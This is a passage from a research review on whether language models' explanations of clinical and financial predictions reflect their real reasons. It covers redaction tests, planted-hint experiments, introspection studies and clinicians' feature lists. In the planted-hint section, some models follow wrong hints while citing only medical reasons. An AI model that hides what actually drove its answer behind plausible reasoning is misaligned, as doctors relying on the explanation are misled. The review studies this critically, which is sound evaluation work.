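The finding that lists from repeated runs barely overlap calls for similar caution. The average Jaccard index (shared items divided by items on either list) ranged from 0.03 to 0.13 across the models. Two five-item lists with one item in common would score 0.11. Different models agreed on the answer 81% of the time, yet their lists had an average index of only 0.088. But the models chose their own wording, so "cardiac anomalies" in one run and "overriding great vessel" in the next could count as two different reasons. In the financial adviser study described earlier, most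 of the variation between runs disappeared when the model had to use fixed names. The low overlap that Bolla and colleagues found is probably due more to differences in wording than to differences in reasons.

### The same test on three closed models

Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, avoided the labelling problem. They gave 100 MedQA questions to ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model had to reason in at most five steps and support each step with an exact quotation from the question. The researchers then replaced one quotation at a time with "REDACTED" and ran the model again.

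| Model | Steps whose removal changed the answer | Accuracy on full questions | Average accuracy after removals |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 10% | 92% | 90% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 12% | 86% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11% | 89% | 84% |

Most single steps, then, were not necessary for the answer. Afolabi and colleagues go further and conclude that removing steps improved predictions more often than it harmed them. They base this on how often removals corrected wrong answers (31% for ChatGPT-5) and how often they spoiled right ones (5%).

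But there were 92 right answers and only 8 wrong ones, so removals spoiled nearly twice as many answers (5% of 92, or 4.6) as they corrected (31% of 8, or about 2.5). The same calculation gives a net loss for the other two models, which matches the fall in accuracy in the table. The 31% is also very uncertain, because it is based on eight questions, and wrong answers may be the most likely to change by chance.

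Redacting a phrase from a prompt can leave the same information elsewhere in it. In the study's example, Afolabi and colleagues redacted "recurrent bacterial infections" from a question about a baby, but the next sentence still mentions that he has been in hospital several times because of his bacterial infections. He also has silver hair and unusual white blood cells, which together suggest a rare inherited disease. A model could therefore rely on the infections and still give the same answer after the redaction.

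They describe the results as a lower bound on the influence of the cited steps, since the experiment doesn't detect interactions between steps. That would be right if the models always gave the same answer to the same question, but the experiment included no repeats with nothing changed, so some of the 10% to 12% may be chance.

Both studies also used public exam questions that may have been in the models' training data. A model that has memorized the answer doesn't need the clues, so an explanation that cites them would be unfaithful. But the test would not show how the model explains its predictions for a new patient.

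### Planted hints

In another experiment, Afolabi and colleagues added a line to each question stating which answer was correct. When the line was wrong, accuracy collapsed:

| Model | Accuracy without a hint | Accuracy with a wrong hint | Responses that mentioned the wrong hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 89% | 20% | 51% |
| ChatGPT-5 | 91% | 26% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87% | 13% | 0% |

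This is much stronger evidence than the removal tests provide. The effect is far too large to be chance, and nothing else in the question could substitute for a wrong hint. ChatGPT-5's and Gemini's explanations gave only medical reasons for answers that the hint had usually determined.

The design has some limits. Following the hint isn't necessarily a mistake, since a user who says which answer is correct may be right, so only the failure to mention the hint counts against the models. Afolabi and colleagues searched for set phrases to find mentions of the hint, which could miss indirect ones, although their manual checks agreed with the search. The prompt also limited the reasoning to two to four sentences, but this was enough room for Claude to mention the hint. Claude followed wrong hints about 80% of the time, whether or not it mentioned them.

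Patients' records contain similar hints. If the invented patient's notes included another doctor's remark that she was unlikely to survive, a model might raise its risk estimate because of the remark but list only laboratory results and vital signs as its reasons. Testing this would require running the model on the record with and without the remark.

Not every test found a hidden influence. Afolabi and colleagues also gave the models three worked examples in which the correct answer was always option B. When B was wrong in the test question, the models chose it only 1% to 2% of the time. None of their explanations mentioned the answer's position, which seems not to have affected their choices.

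The same study asked five physicians and ten lay people to rate the models' replies to 30 medical questions from an online forum. The physicians generally rated ChatGPT-5 highest, while the lay participants rated all three models about equally. The physicians rated logical consistency, medical accuracy, completeness, urgency and potential harm. The abstract describes their ratings as assessments of faithfulness, but none of these criteria would show whether a reply gave the model's real reasons. The physicians could have given top marks to the explanations that left out the hint, if the medical content was convincing.

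### Irrelevant facts in psychiatric risk scores

Facts less blunt than a hint can also influence a prediction. Panda, Bose and Joshi (2026), in *Reliability Auditing for Downstream LLM tasks in Psychiatry*, invented 50 patients, each with 15 relevant features such as diagnosis, depression score and sleep. Four models estimated each patient's risk of being admitted to hospital. The researchers then added facts such as eye color, favorite season and preferred phone, five at a time, up to 50. They used four prompts and ran every combination five times, making 44,000 runs in total.

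For each patient, they measured how far the average risk had moved from the average without the added facts, ignoring direction, and tested whether this distance grew as the facts accumulated. The results differed greatly between models. At the study's own corrected threshold for significance (*p* below about 0.004), the distance grew:

- in GPT-4o mini, under all four prompts
- in Llama 3.3 70B, under three
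- in Claude Sonnet 4.6, under one
- in Gemini 2.5 Flash, under none

The abstract's statement that the effect appeared across all models and prompts is therefore too strong. There is good evidence, at least for GPT-4o mini, that shifts were larger with more irrelevant facts.

Panda and colleagues also report that the first five facts caused the biggest jump, and infer that even a little irrelevant information can make a model unreliable. The jump may be partly an artefact of the measure. The baseline's distance from itself is zero, but any new set of runs will differ from it by chance. If single predictions had a standard deviation of 0.03, as in the invented patient example, two averages of five runs would typically differ by about 0.015 even with identical records. A second set of runs on the original 15 features would have shown how much of the first jump was noise.

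Some of the added facts may also have been relevant. They include whether the patient exercises, is religious, volunteers or has a partner, and a psychiatrist might reasonably take some of these into account.

The models also gave numerical weights for the features, and these did include the added facts. Some responses gave liking vegetables a weight of −0.2 and picking up litter −0.1. One gave a driving licence +0.5, calling it a potential barrier to accessing care. These weights were often similar in size to those for age or even diagnosis. Panda and colleagues say they did not check whether the weights matched the features' real effects. Two of the prompts required the contributions to sum exactly to the total, which may have led the models to assign a number to every feature.

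A shorter explanation would probably leave such facts out. Suppose the invented patient's record also contained 50 trivial facts, and each raised the predicted risk by 0.002. Together they would raise it by 0.10, as much as age does, but none would come close to the top five features. The list could describe the five largest effects accurately and still omit the important combined effect of the trivial facts.

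### Stated directions in financial predictions

The closest comparison of stated with measured importance on tabular data is the loan study by AlMarri and colleagues, which found Gemma-2-9B's error about debt-to-income ratio. The study compared stated and measured directions in detail for only two of its 21 features, so it cannot show how common such errors are.

In a broader follow-up, *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025) tested four small open models on predicting bankruptcy, loan repayment and the expiry of professional licences. They asked each model whether each of 47 numerical features would have a positive, neutral or negative impact. To check the answers, they calculated the correlation between each feature's value and its SHAP value, counting anything between −0.1 and 0.1 as neutral. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

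| Model | Agreement when giving only a direction | Agreement when also giving a short reason |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 50.0% | 57.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 45.6% | 47.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 28.9% | 37.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 25.0% | 29.4% |

AlMarri and colleagues conclude that these models can't identify a feature's effect on their own predictions. In the bankruptcy task, Qwen and Mistral each described the effect of their most influential feature as positive when the measured effect was strongly negative. The researchers suggest that the models were responding to words in the features' names, such as "profit" or "liabilities", and propose replacing the names with neutral labels to test this.

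The wording of the question may partly explain this result. The prompt asked what impact a feature would have "on the classification task", so "positive" could mean that the feature would be useful rather than that higher values would raise the probability of bankruptcy. The loan study's earlier prompt, which asked about the impact on the application, was clearer.

The measured directions are also uncertain. These models were poor predictors, with an average ROC-AUC between 0.53 and 0.64, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. If a feature barely affects the predictions, the sign of its correlation may be mostly noise. Asking for a reason also helped less consistently than AlMarri and colleagues suggest. Agreement rose in seven of the twelve combinations of model and task, fell in four and stayed the same in one. The largest model had nine billion parameters, so the results may not apply to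 the much stronger models that hospitals could use today.

### GPT-4o's scores for another model's predictions

In *Understanding Transformer-Based Classifications of Medical Text Using a Large Language Model*, Zhou, Saha and colleagues had GPT-4o score the importance of every token in 200 texts. The study does not test self-report, though its results can look relevant. GPT-4o's two sets of scores achieved an area over the perturbation curve of 0.025 and 0.029, compared with 0.222 for SHAP and 0.225 for integrated gradients, a method that uses the model's internal calculations.

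GPT-4o was explaining predictions made by another model, BioLinkBERT, which the researchers had trained to judge whether published medical studies used rigorous methods. The result therefore gives no evidence about whether GPT-4o can report its own reasons for a prediction about a patient.

The result does provide evidence about a different ability, explaining another model's predictions. Unlike the narrators in the studies described earlier, GPT-4o could run experiments. It masked each token individually and received BioLinkBERT's new prediction, then tried 100 to 300 further combinations of its own choosing. It also defined importance sensibly, almost always as the change in predicted probability. Even so, its scores had almost no correlation with those from SHAP or integrated gradients.

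GPT-4o most likely failed because it lost track of the numbers. The texts averaged about 400 tokens, many of them fragments of words, and the model had to produce scores in batches of 20 from a long history of results. Zhou and colleagues attribute the failure to its limited ability to combine such results, but note that other prompts might work better. They used a November 2024 version of GPT-4o, and a newer model that could write and run a short program would probably do much better. The task would also be far easier with ten features instead of 400 tokens.

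SHAP and integrated gradients, two standard methods of measuring importance, had nearly equal scores in the comparison, but the correlation between their values for individual tokens was only 0.37. So a model's stated list of important features could match one method fairly well and the other poorly.

### More favourable results

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, however, found that a model's stated reasons helped other models predict what it would do. Its tests included records about heart disease, diabetes and breast cancer. The researchers compared pairs of real records that differed in one or two features, which avoids the impossible patients and gaps in the text that deleting features can create. Stated reasons were most useful for diabetes, where they provided 42.8% of the possible improvement in predictions.

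The researchers also estimated how much of the remaining error came from chance. They ran two models repeatedly and calculated how well a predictor could do if it always knew the model's most likely answer. For Qwen3-32B, such a predictor would achieve 77.8% of the possible improvement, compared with 35.6% for predictors using the explanations. For Gemma-3-27B, the figures were 91.0% and 34.9%. Chance therefore explained some, but less than half, of the shortfall for both models.

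Much of the benefit of an explanation may come from general knowledge about the task. When the researchers replaced a model's explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer, the replacement was almost as useful. The GPT-5 family had the largest drop, with the improvement falling from 35.9% to 31.7% of the maximum. The small advantage of a model's own explanation is still informative, because a reader's medical knowledge can't account for it.

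Some explanations made predictions worse. In about 6% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors predicted wrongly after reading the explanation. For breast cancer, this was 1.83 times as likely when the two records differed in whether the patient had received radiation therapy. It was no more likely than usual when they differed in the tumour's degree of malignancy, even though malignancy had the largest effect on the models' answers. Explanations can evidently be reliable about the most important feature but misleading about a less important one.

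## Whether models can report their own feature weights

Explanations sometimes help to predict what a model will do, as they did for the heart disease and diabetes records, but this doesn't show how the model arrived at them. The model's statement that lactate mattered most for the invented patient may depend on whatever produced the 0.60, or it may be a good guess based on the general knowledge of intensive care that any doctor has.

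If a model's report of its feature weights is a guess, it will be right as long as the model behaves as people expect, but wrong when the prediction depends on something odd, such as insurance type, which is when a doctor most needs the explanation. Researchers say a model has *privileged access* when its report instead draws on information about its own workings that an outside observer lacks.

### Telling access from a guess

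An accurate report does not prove that a model has access to its own internal activity. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, re-examined an experiment that appeared to show such access, in which a Llama model learned from a few examples to predict labels that other researchers had computed from its internal activity. Simple classifiers that saw only the input words predicted the labels at least as well. In another version of the task, Singh and colleagues broke the link between the labels and the meaning of the sentences, and the model's accuracy fell almost to the level it would have reached by always giving the most common label.

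Researchers can test whether a model is only guessing its feature weights in two main ways. They can give the model weights that nobody could guess, then ask it to report them. Or they can let a second model study the first one's behaviour and see whether it explains that behaviour as well as the first model does.

### Random weights for invented decision-makers

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, took the first approach with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. They invented 100 decision-makers, each with one kind of choice to make. Macbeth chose between condos, for example, and Thor between refrigerators. The two options always differed in the same five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height, and each decision-maker had a random weight between −100 and 100 for each attribute. The option with the higher score won:

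score = sum over the five attributes of (weight × attribute's position in its range, from 0 to 1)

Suppose Macbeth has a weight of 100 for ceiling height and −60 for floor area, and the condos are otherwise equal. A condo with a medium ceiling height (0.5) and the largest possible floor area (1.0) scores 50 − 60 = −10. One with a slightly lower ceiling (0.4) and a small floor area (0.2) scores 40 − 12 = 28, so Macbeth chooses the smaller condo.

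Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned both models on 50 choices by each decision-maker, 5,000 in all. The training data contained the choices but never the weights. They then had to find out what the models had learned, since a model might not have picked up Macbeth's weights exactly. Each model made 50 new choices for every decision-maker, and a logistic regression estimated the weights behind them:

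log-odds of choosing option A = constant + sum over attributes of (used weight × difference between A and B)

The difference is again a fraction of the attribute's range. The weights the models used are a form of measured importance, averaged over many decisions. They correlated with the random weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini, so the training had worked well.

The researchers showed each model more pairs of options and asked it to report, without stating its choice, how heavily it was weighting each attribute on a scale from −100 to 100. They did this ten times for each decision-maker and averaged the answers. Each choice and each report took place in a separate conversation, so the models could not infer the weights by looking back at their choices.

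The correlation between stated and used weights was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. When the original models, which had not seen the training choices, answered the same questions, their stated weights had correlations of only 0.10 and −0.01 with the weights the trained models used. This control tests whether common-sense guesses could have predicted those weights, since training might have left some common-sense preferences in place, such as a slight preference for large condos in GPT-4o. The low correlations show that such guesses had almost no predictive value.

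### Training models to report more accurately

In a second experiment, Plunkett and colleagues trained the models on correct reports for 50 of the decision-makers and tested them on the other 50, then swapped the halves. A third experiment used 100 new decision-makers whose preferences the models had never been trained on, so a model asked which cereal Jean Valjean would prefer had to rely on whatever weights it already used. The researchers estimated those weights from 100 choices for each decision-maker.

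| Correlation between stated and used weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights, stated by the original model | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Random weights, after training on choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Random weights, after training on reports as well | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Models' existing weights, before training on reports | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Models' existing weights, after training on reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

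The researchers note that 0.80 is about the highest correlation anyone has found for people reporting their own weights.

The last two rows are the most relevant to a hospital, which would want to know about weights that nobody set on purpose. They are also the hardest to interpret. A model's existing ideas about cereal presumably come from common sense, so an outsider using common sense should be able to guess them fairly well, and the experiment did not compare the model's reports with such guesses.

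Because the weights were random, the improvement can't come from better common sense, but it could come partly from learning the answer format. The model is asked how *heavily* it weighted each attribute and isn't told what a negative number means. A model that strongly prefers quiet refrigerators might reasonably write 80 for noise when the correct answer is −80. A few examples with negative weights would correct this and raise the correlation, even if the model had learned nothing new about its own choices. Scoring the direction and size of each weight separately would show how much of the gain came from learning the format.

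At a correlation of 0.54, the stated weights account for only 29% of the variation in the used weights (0.54 squared), and even at 0.74 they account for only 55%. If the weights followed a normal distribution, a correlation of 0.54 would mean that a report had the right direction for about 68% of attributes, compared with 50% by chance. At 0.75 it would be 77%. Some of the shortfall is measurement error, since 50 choices between two options can't determine five weights exactly. Still, a doctor would not be happy with an explanation that was wrong about whether a feature raised or lowered the risk about a quarter of the time.

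### Why medicine makes guessing hard to rule out

Random weights, such as Macbeth's dislike of floor space, work as a test because a model can't learn them from its training text. Clinical weights are less suitable because textbooks explain why high lactate is dangerous, and some risk scores, such as the Geneva score for blood clots in the lungs, have published point values. *LLM-Select* found that GPT-4 could rate the importance of medical features without seeing any patient data. A model could learn from the same textbooks both to raise its prediction when lactate is high and to state that lactate matters. The two would then agree even if the statement had no connection to the prediction.

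In the invented patient, a guess can correlate well with the effects of removing each feature. The model's stated weights had a correlation of 0.75 with those effects, which looks as good as the best result from Plunkett and colleagues. But suppose a clinician who has never seen the model's predictions gives lactate 40 points, blood pressure 25, creatinine 15, and urine output and respiratory rate 10 each. Those weights have a correlation of 0.62 with the same effects. Only the gap between 0.62 and 0.75 could be evidence that the model has access to its own feature weights, and all of that gap comes from the model listing age instead of urine output, though many clinicians would have listed age too.

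Anyone testing a medical model should therefore collect outsiders' guesses about which features matter and look most closely at those where the model's behaviour differs from the guesses. For this patient, those features are insurance type, which matters more than a clinician would expect, and creatinine, which matters less than expected when it alone is removed, and the model's report was wrong about both.

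Researchers could also copy the random-weights design directly by training a model on invented patients whose risk follows an arbitrary rule, with heart rate counting for far more than lactate, and asking it for the weights. Accurate answers would show that models can report weights for clinical features, but not that a hospital's own model does so. The regression step already works on clinical decisions. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) uses regression to estimate how much language models and physicians prioritise values such as patient autonomy and avoiding harm, although these are ethical values rather than features of a patient's record.

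### Accurate choices without accurate reports

In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) repeated the first experiment on open models, whose internal activity they could examine. They trained five sizes of Qwen3, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, on the choices of 100 characters. All five learned to choose well, and the weights they used correlated with the intended weights at roughly 0.9. Only the largest began to report its weights accurately. The reports from the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters were worse than random, tending to state the opposite of the weights the models used, and nobody has explained why.

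In a better-tuned run of the 32-billion-parameter model, the reports lagged far behind the choices:

| Training step | Used and intended weights | Stated and used weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

The training included no examples of reports, so the improvement from 0.25 to 0.83 can't have come from learning to fill in the form. This is stronger evidence of real self-knowledge than the original study provided. The model was already choosing well at step 1,000, before its reports became accurate, so skill at a task doesn't show that a model's reports are accurate. In Google's 31-billion-parameter Gemma-4, by contrast, reports and choices improved together in the runs that produced accurate reports, and in other runs the reports never became accurate.

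Before any training on the characters, all but the smallest Qwen3 model reported their weights better than chance. Atkinson and colleagues suspect common sense guided both the choices and the reports. If so, this is the same problem that affects clinical weights.

The researchers also looked for an internal difference between the models that reported accurately and those that didn't. A language model processes text through a series of layers. In the accurate version of Qwen3-32B, the learned preferences were stored five or six layers earlier. Perhaps the parts of the network that put information into words could only use what was stored early enough. To test this, the researchers returned to the 14-billion-parameter model, which had reported badly when they trained all 40 of its layers. When they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20, its reports became much more accurate.

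Next they built 32 pairs of models that made similar choices but differed in how accurately they reported their weights. For each model they scored how much each added component contributed to choosing and to reporting, then measured the similarity between the two patterns. The similarity averaged 0.34 in the accurate models and 0.08 in the inaccurate ones. This is some evidence that accurate reports shared a cause with the choices they described. But the two groups overlapped, so the method can't yet establish whether an individual model's reports and choices share a cause. An accurate model with low similarity might be producing correct reports through a separate process.

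When Qwen3-32B reasoned in writing before answering, its reports stayed comparatively accurate throughout training, although the researchers checked this in only one training run.

### Whether a model explains itself better than another model can

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) used a second model as the control. In their input-ablation task, the target model answered multiple-choice questions that came with a hint, such as "The answer is B". An explainer model then read the question and the hint and predicted whether removing the hint would change the target's answer, and what the answer would be without it. The researchers checked these predictions by removing the hint and running the target again.

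Each target had two explainers trained on the same kind of data, one that started as a copy of the target and one that started as a different model. The table shows the percentage of explanations that were right about both the change and the answer.

| Target | Trained copy of the target | Trained different model | Target with no training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 83.4% | 58.1% (Llama) | 8.9% |
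| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.8% | 56.7% (Qwen) | 8.1% |

Training made a large difference. Without it, Qwen predicted only 8.6% of the time that removing the hint would change its answer, although removing it changed the answer to two-thirds of the test questions. This fits the medical experiment in which ChatGPT-5 and Gemini never mentioned the wrong hints they followed.

The design may explain why the copy beat the other model by 25 points for Qwen but only 7 for Llama. The hints named one of four options at random, so about three-quarters should have contradicted the answer Qwen would have given without a hint. If the test questions were a fair sample, Qwen must have followed about nine in ten of those hints. A copy of Qwen could therefore score well by answering the question itself and assuming that Qwen would switch to the hinted option. Llama can't do this as easily because it would answer many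 questions differently from Qwen.

Llama followed only about half of the contradictory hints, so its explainers had to judge whether it would follow each one. The copy of Llama scored 74.2 out of 100 when judged only on whether the answer would change, and Qwen scored 71.3. Much of the self-explanation advantage may come from a model's ability to produce its own answers, and only a little from insight into what influenced them.

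Karvonen and colleagues ran a similar comparison with the same two model families. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict whether a particular edit to a prompt would change a model's behaviour, using a wide range of behaviours found in real conversations. Each model was trained to make these predictions about itself and about the other, and did no better on itself. The model making the prediction could read the other model's or its own original response, so it did not have to work out what that response would be. A doctor who asks a model for its reasons can likewise already see its prediction of 0.60.

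The models trained on their own behaviour were also only about as good at predicting the effects of edits as Claude Opus 4.8, which received the same transcripts but no training on the targets.

Even a real advantage might come from similarity. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the objection that models are generally better at predicting models that resemble them, and a model resembles itself most closely. Another task in the study by Li and colleagues supports this objection. Explainers described what patterns of internal activity in Llama-3.1-8B represented, and the slightly older Llama-3-8B scored 77.0, compared with 76.2 for Llama-3.1-8B itself. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B did no better than either.

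Singh and colleagues add that a model can use its own internal activity more easily than another model can, because the other model must first translate it. That is a good explanation for tasks in which the explainer received such activity as input, but it doesn't fit the hint task, where both explainers read only text.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* did find a small advantage for models' own explanations over those from other model families. The evidence is therefore mixed, and any advantage in predicting the effect of a change to the input is often small.

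### What the training teaches

A model trained on correct reports might learn only what such reports usually look like. Training can also change the model's behaviour, so that its reports describe an earlier version of the model.

In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) tested this by training models to explain their original behaviour while penalising them for drifting from it. The models still drifted somewhat. When the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, they described the new behaviour 79% of the time for hints in multiple-choice questions, 82% for moral judgements of people's stories and 63% for refusals of requests. Models that had only memorised the training explanations should have kept describing the old behaviour. Without the penalty, the models drifted further and their explanations matched the old behaviour better.

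The effect held in some demanding tests. Guo and colleagues trained Qwen on explanations of Llama's behaviour, which were right for Qwen only 53% of the time. Qwen's explanations still matched its own behaviour best, although their accuracy fell from 88% to 69%. Another model learned answers to nonsense questions without seeing explanations for them, and then explained the influence of hints on those answers with 90.5% accuracy.

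This is good evidence against simple imitation, but weaker evidence that the training would carry over to other tasks, because each model was trained and tested on one kind of cue. Karvonen and colleagues cite a training method that gained 35 percentage points when the cue was a planted hint and only 2 on more general questions. Their own training on predicting the effects of edits did carry over to new kinds of prompts. But when they trained models to write open-ended explanations, which are closer to what a doctor would read, the explanations misled strong predictors by making specific claims that were often wrong. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) reports a similar limit for models trained to describe their own internal signals. The skill did not extend to neurons or layers that were missing from the training.

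A trained report could also be accurate without the model examining how it makes any particular choice. Training on Macbeth's choices might store the fact that Macbeth dislikes large condos, which the model could later retrieve. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, and Singh and colleagues regard it as the main gap in an otherwise well-controlled study. A stored fact would be enough for judging whether a model's usual weights are sensible, but it would be less useful for the invented patient, whose 0.60 might depend on an unusual combination of values. The experiments with random weights used a rule in which every attribute counts the same way in every decision, so they can't show whether a model would report that low blood pressure mattered only because lactate was also high.

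None of these training experiments used patients' records. If the results did transfer to such records, the method would be very practical because, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out, anyone can ask a model a follow-up question in an ordinary chat, without special tools or access to its internal activity. To test this, a hospital could train a model on measured feature effects for some patients, then compare the model's reports for other patients with new measurements and with the estimates of a second model trained on the same data.

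## Choosing the clinicians' list of features

Testing whether a model names the same features as clinicians requires a list from the clinicians, because comparing the model's list with its own behaviour does not show this. For the invented patient, the model named four of the clinicians' five features, missing urine output. Whether that is a good result depends on how the clinicians made their list and how much they disagreed among themselves.

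### What to ask the clinicians

Clinicians can list the features that matter for predicting death in intensive care generally, or those that matter for a particular patient. A general list takes less work because the same list is used for every patient, but the comparison is fair only when the model's stated features are also meant to apply generally. If a patient has a normal lactate and a temperature of 33°C, a clinician might well put temperature first, and a model that did the same would score worse against a general list.

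The clinicians also need to judge the same outcome as the model. In *Judgement analysis of case severity and future risk of disability*, Irish general practitioners gave more weight to biomedical signs when judging the severity of a patient's back pain, and more to motivation and self-esteem when judging the risk of future disability. Clinicians asked which features show how ill the invented patient is now may likewise choose different features than if they were asked which ones predict whether she will die.

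King, Cooper and colleagues (2020), in *Leveraging Eye Tracking to Prioritize Relevant Medical Record Data*, came close to the design needed here. They asked intensive care physicians to tick the relevant items in patients' records, and gave each of 18 cases to four physicians. But the physicians were preparing a summary for the morning ward round, so they might have ticked an item because colleagues would want to hear about it. They could also read the free-text notes, whereas the machine-learning models trained on their choices received only the structured data. If clinicians have information that a language model doesn't receive, the two lists can differ for reasons unrelated to medical judgement. Clinicians should therefore read exactly the text the model received, even though few doctors would normally judge a patient from ten facts.

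Clinicians who answer in their own words can mention something like frailty, but someone then has to match their words to features, which raises all the problems described earlier for models' rationales. A fixed menu avoids this but can encourage people to choose too many features. In *General practitioners' tacit and stated policies*, Evans, Harries and colleagues (1995) asked British doctors to rate from 0 to 10 how much each of 13 features had influenced their decisions about cholesterol-lowering drugs. The average doctor rated about ten of the 13 above zero. When a researcher asks about every feature in turn, doctors can easily say that each one matters a little. The best solution is probably to give clinicians and the model the same question, menu and length limit.

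### Choosing before seeing the model's answer

In many studies, clinicians give their opinion only after seeing an explanation. In *Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery*, five clinicians rated SHAP explanations on seven questions, with average scores from 3.60 to 4.60. But agreeing that a ranking makes sense is much easier than coming up with the same ranking. In *Explainable AI for mental health emergency returns*, two evaluators agreed perfectly on whether a language model's narratives matched the SHAP ranking. Because they were given the ranking, their agreement doesn't show how often two clinicians would have chosen the same features.

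People also tend to stay close to an answer they have already seen (anchoring). In the melanoma experiment described earlier, a classifier's wrong advice made lay participants less accurate even without an explanation, though it affected doctors less. A clinician who would have left age off the invented patient's list might see it on the model's list and decide it belongs. The change may be sensible, but the overlap would no longer show that the clinician and the model had reached the same view independently.

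Clinicians can also influence models. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) gave language models 61 published cases, first without and then with an expert's list of possible diagnoses and next steps. The models had instructions to do their own analysis. With the expert's list, the share of runs in which a model listed at least three of the expert's diagnoses rose from 65.8% to 93.5%. For next steps, it rose from 20.3% to 53.8%. The study tested diagnoses and recommendations rather than predictive features, but a model could copy features just as easily.

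A patient's record may also reveal which features clinicians consider important. If a doctor has written that the rising lactate is worrying, the model can repeat this, and the researcher will count it as agreement with clinicians. It is better to remove such assessments from the text given to both the model and the clinicians, or at least to check whether agreement falls without them.

I am less sure whether clinicians should see the predicted risk of 0.60. Without it, some will think the patient is at low risk and choose reassuring features, while the model lists reasons for concern. But clinicians who see the number may look for reasons to justify it. I would first have each clinician write down a risk estimate and a list of features. I would then compare lists separately for the clinicians whose estimates were close to the model's.

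Software can enforce the order. In *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*, Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026) had clinicians rate explanations without knowing which method had produced them, and locked those ratings before revealing the analysis behind each explanation. A study of feature lists could lock clinicians' choices in the same way.

### How far clinicians agree with one another

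If doctors choose different features for the same patient, no model can agree closely with all of them. There is little direct evidence on whether doctors differ in this way, but several studies measured something related.

Ferreira Santos, de Brito Duarte and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models approach clinician performance in ESC cardiovascular risk stratification*, asked eight clinicians to sort 30 invented patients into three classes of cardiovascular risk. Three senior cardiologists set the reference answers. The clinicians' agreement with these answers ranged from 0.15 to 0.93 on weighted kappa, where 0 is chance, 1 is perfect and near misses count less than large errors. The pooled figure for all eight was 0.52. The task was to apply a European guideline, so part of the spread probably reflects mistakes rather than legitimate differences of opinion. The clinicians also chose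 a risk class, not features, and two doctors can have different reasons for agreeing that a patient is at high risk.

Yeo and colleagues asked four specialists which explanation in each of 50 pairs was more faithful. Their agreement was no better than chance (kappa = −0.06). However, one specialist called 45 of the pairs ties and another called none, so much of the disagreement may have been about when to call a tie. "Faithful" also meant that the text accurately conveyed the analysis it came from, not that the features it mentioned were important.

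Doctors may find it harder to agree on reasons than on actions. In *Clinician Decisions After Notification of Elevated Blood Pressure Measurements*, two physicians reviewed records of how colleagues had responded to alerts. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.96 on whether the colleague had acted, but 0.45 on the documented reason for leaving treatment unchanged.

The ratings that Evans and colleagues collected are the most relevant because 34 doctors rated the same 13 features after judging the same cases. Each doctor said whether a feature made them more likely to prescribe, less likely, or neither. Based on the published counts, two doctors picked at random would give the same answer for about 62% of the features. All 34 said that higher cholesterol made them more likely to prescribe. For smoking, 19 said less likely, 11 said more likely and four said neither, so two doctors picked at random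 would agree only 41% of the time.

Some doctors who were less likely to treat smokers thought the drug would be wasted because smoking was a much greater danger. Others wanted to withhold it until the patient changed their behaviour. These disagreements are more about what to do than about how ill the patient might become. Harries (1995), in *Judgement Analysis of Patient Management*, a thesis from the same research group, found that doctors agreed more about patients' risk of heart disease than about prescribing. A panel that only has to predict death might therefore agree more than these doctors did.

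### Whether clinicians use the features they name

A clinicians' list is also a form of stated importance, and doctors, like models, may be wrong about their own reasons. Psychologists test this with *judgement analysis*. The researcher uses regression to infer the weights behind a doctor's judgements of many cases, then compares them with the weights the doctor reports, as in the experiment on Macbeth's condos. *Do physician outcome judgments and judgment biases contribute to inappropriate use* points out that the regression can predict judgements accurately without showing what the doctor was thinking.

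Evans and colleagues showed each doctor 130 imaginary patients on a computer, and the doctor marked the likelihood of prescribing on a line from 0% to 100%. The researchers generated the patients' features almost independently, so the regression could separate their effects. Afterwards, the doctors rated each feature's influence. The table shows the number of doctors for whom each feature mattered, whether it raised or lowered the likelihood of prescribing.

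| Feature | Said it influenced them (of 34) | Statistically significant weight (of 33) |
|---|---|---|
| Cholesterol level | 34 | 31 |
| High blood pressure | 32 | 8 |
| Diabetes | 31 | 22 |
| Family history of heart disease | 31 | 7 |
| Smoking | 30 | 14 |
| Hardened arteries | 28 | 6 |
| Patient's attitude to treatment | 27 | 16 |

Doctors were usually right when they said they had ignored a feature, but they often reported using features that had no measurable effect on their judgments. On average, they claimed to use about ten features, and about four had significant weights. Evans and colleagues suggest that the doctors knew which risk factors were relevant but could not weigh so many at once.

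The gap is probably smaller than these counts suggest. With 130 cases and a typical fit, a weight had to reach roughly 0.14 to be significant, and even cholesterol averaged only 0.38. A doctor who gave family history a small but real weight could therefore count as not using it.

Harries analysed the same cholesterol task and two others, on preventing migraine and on hormone replacement therapy (HRT). The agreement figures below use Kendall's W, which runs from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (full agreement).

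| | Cholesterol | Migraine | HRT |
|---|---|---|---|
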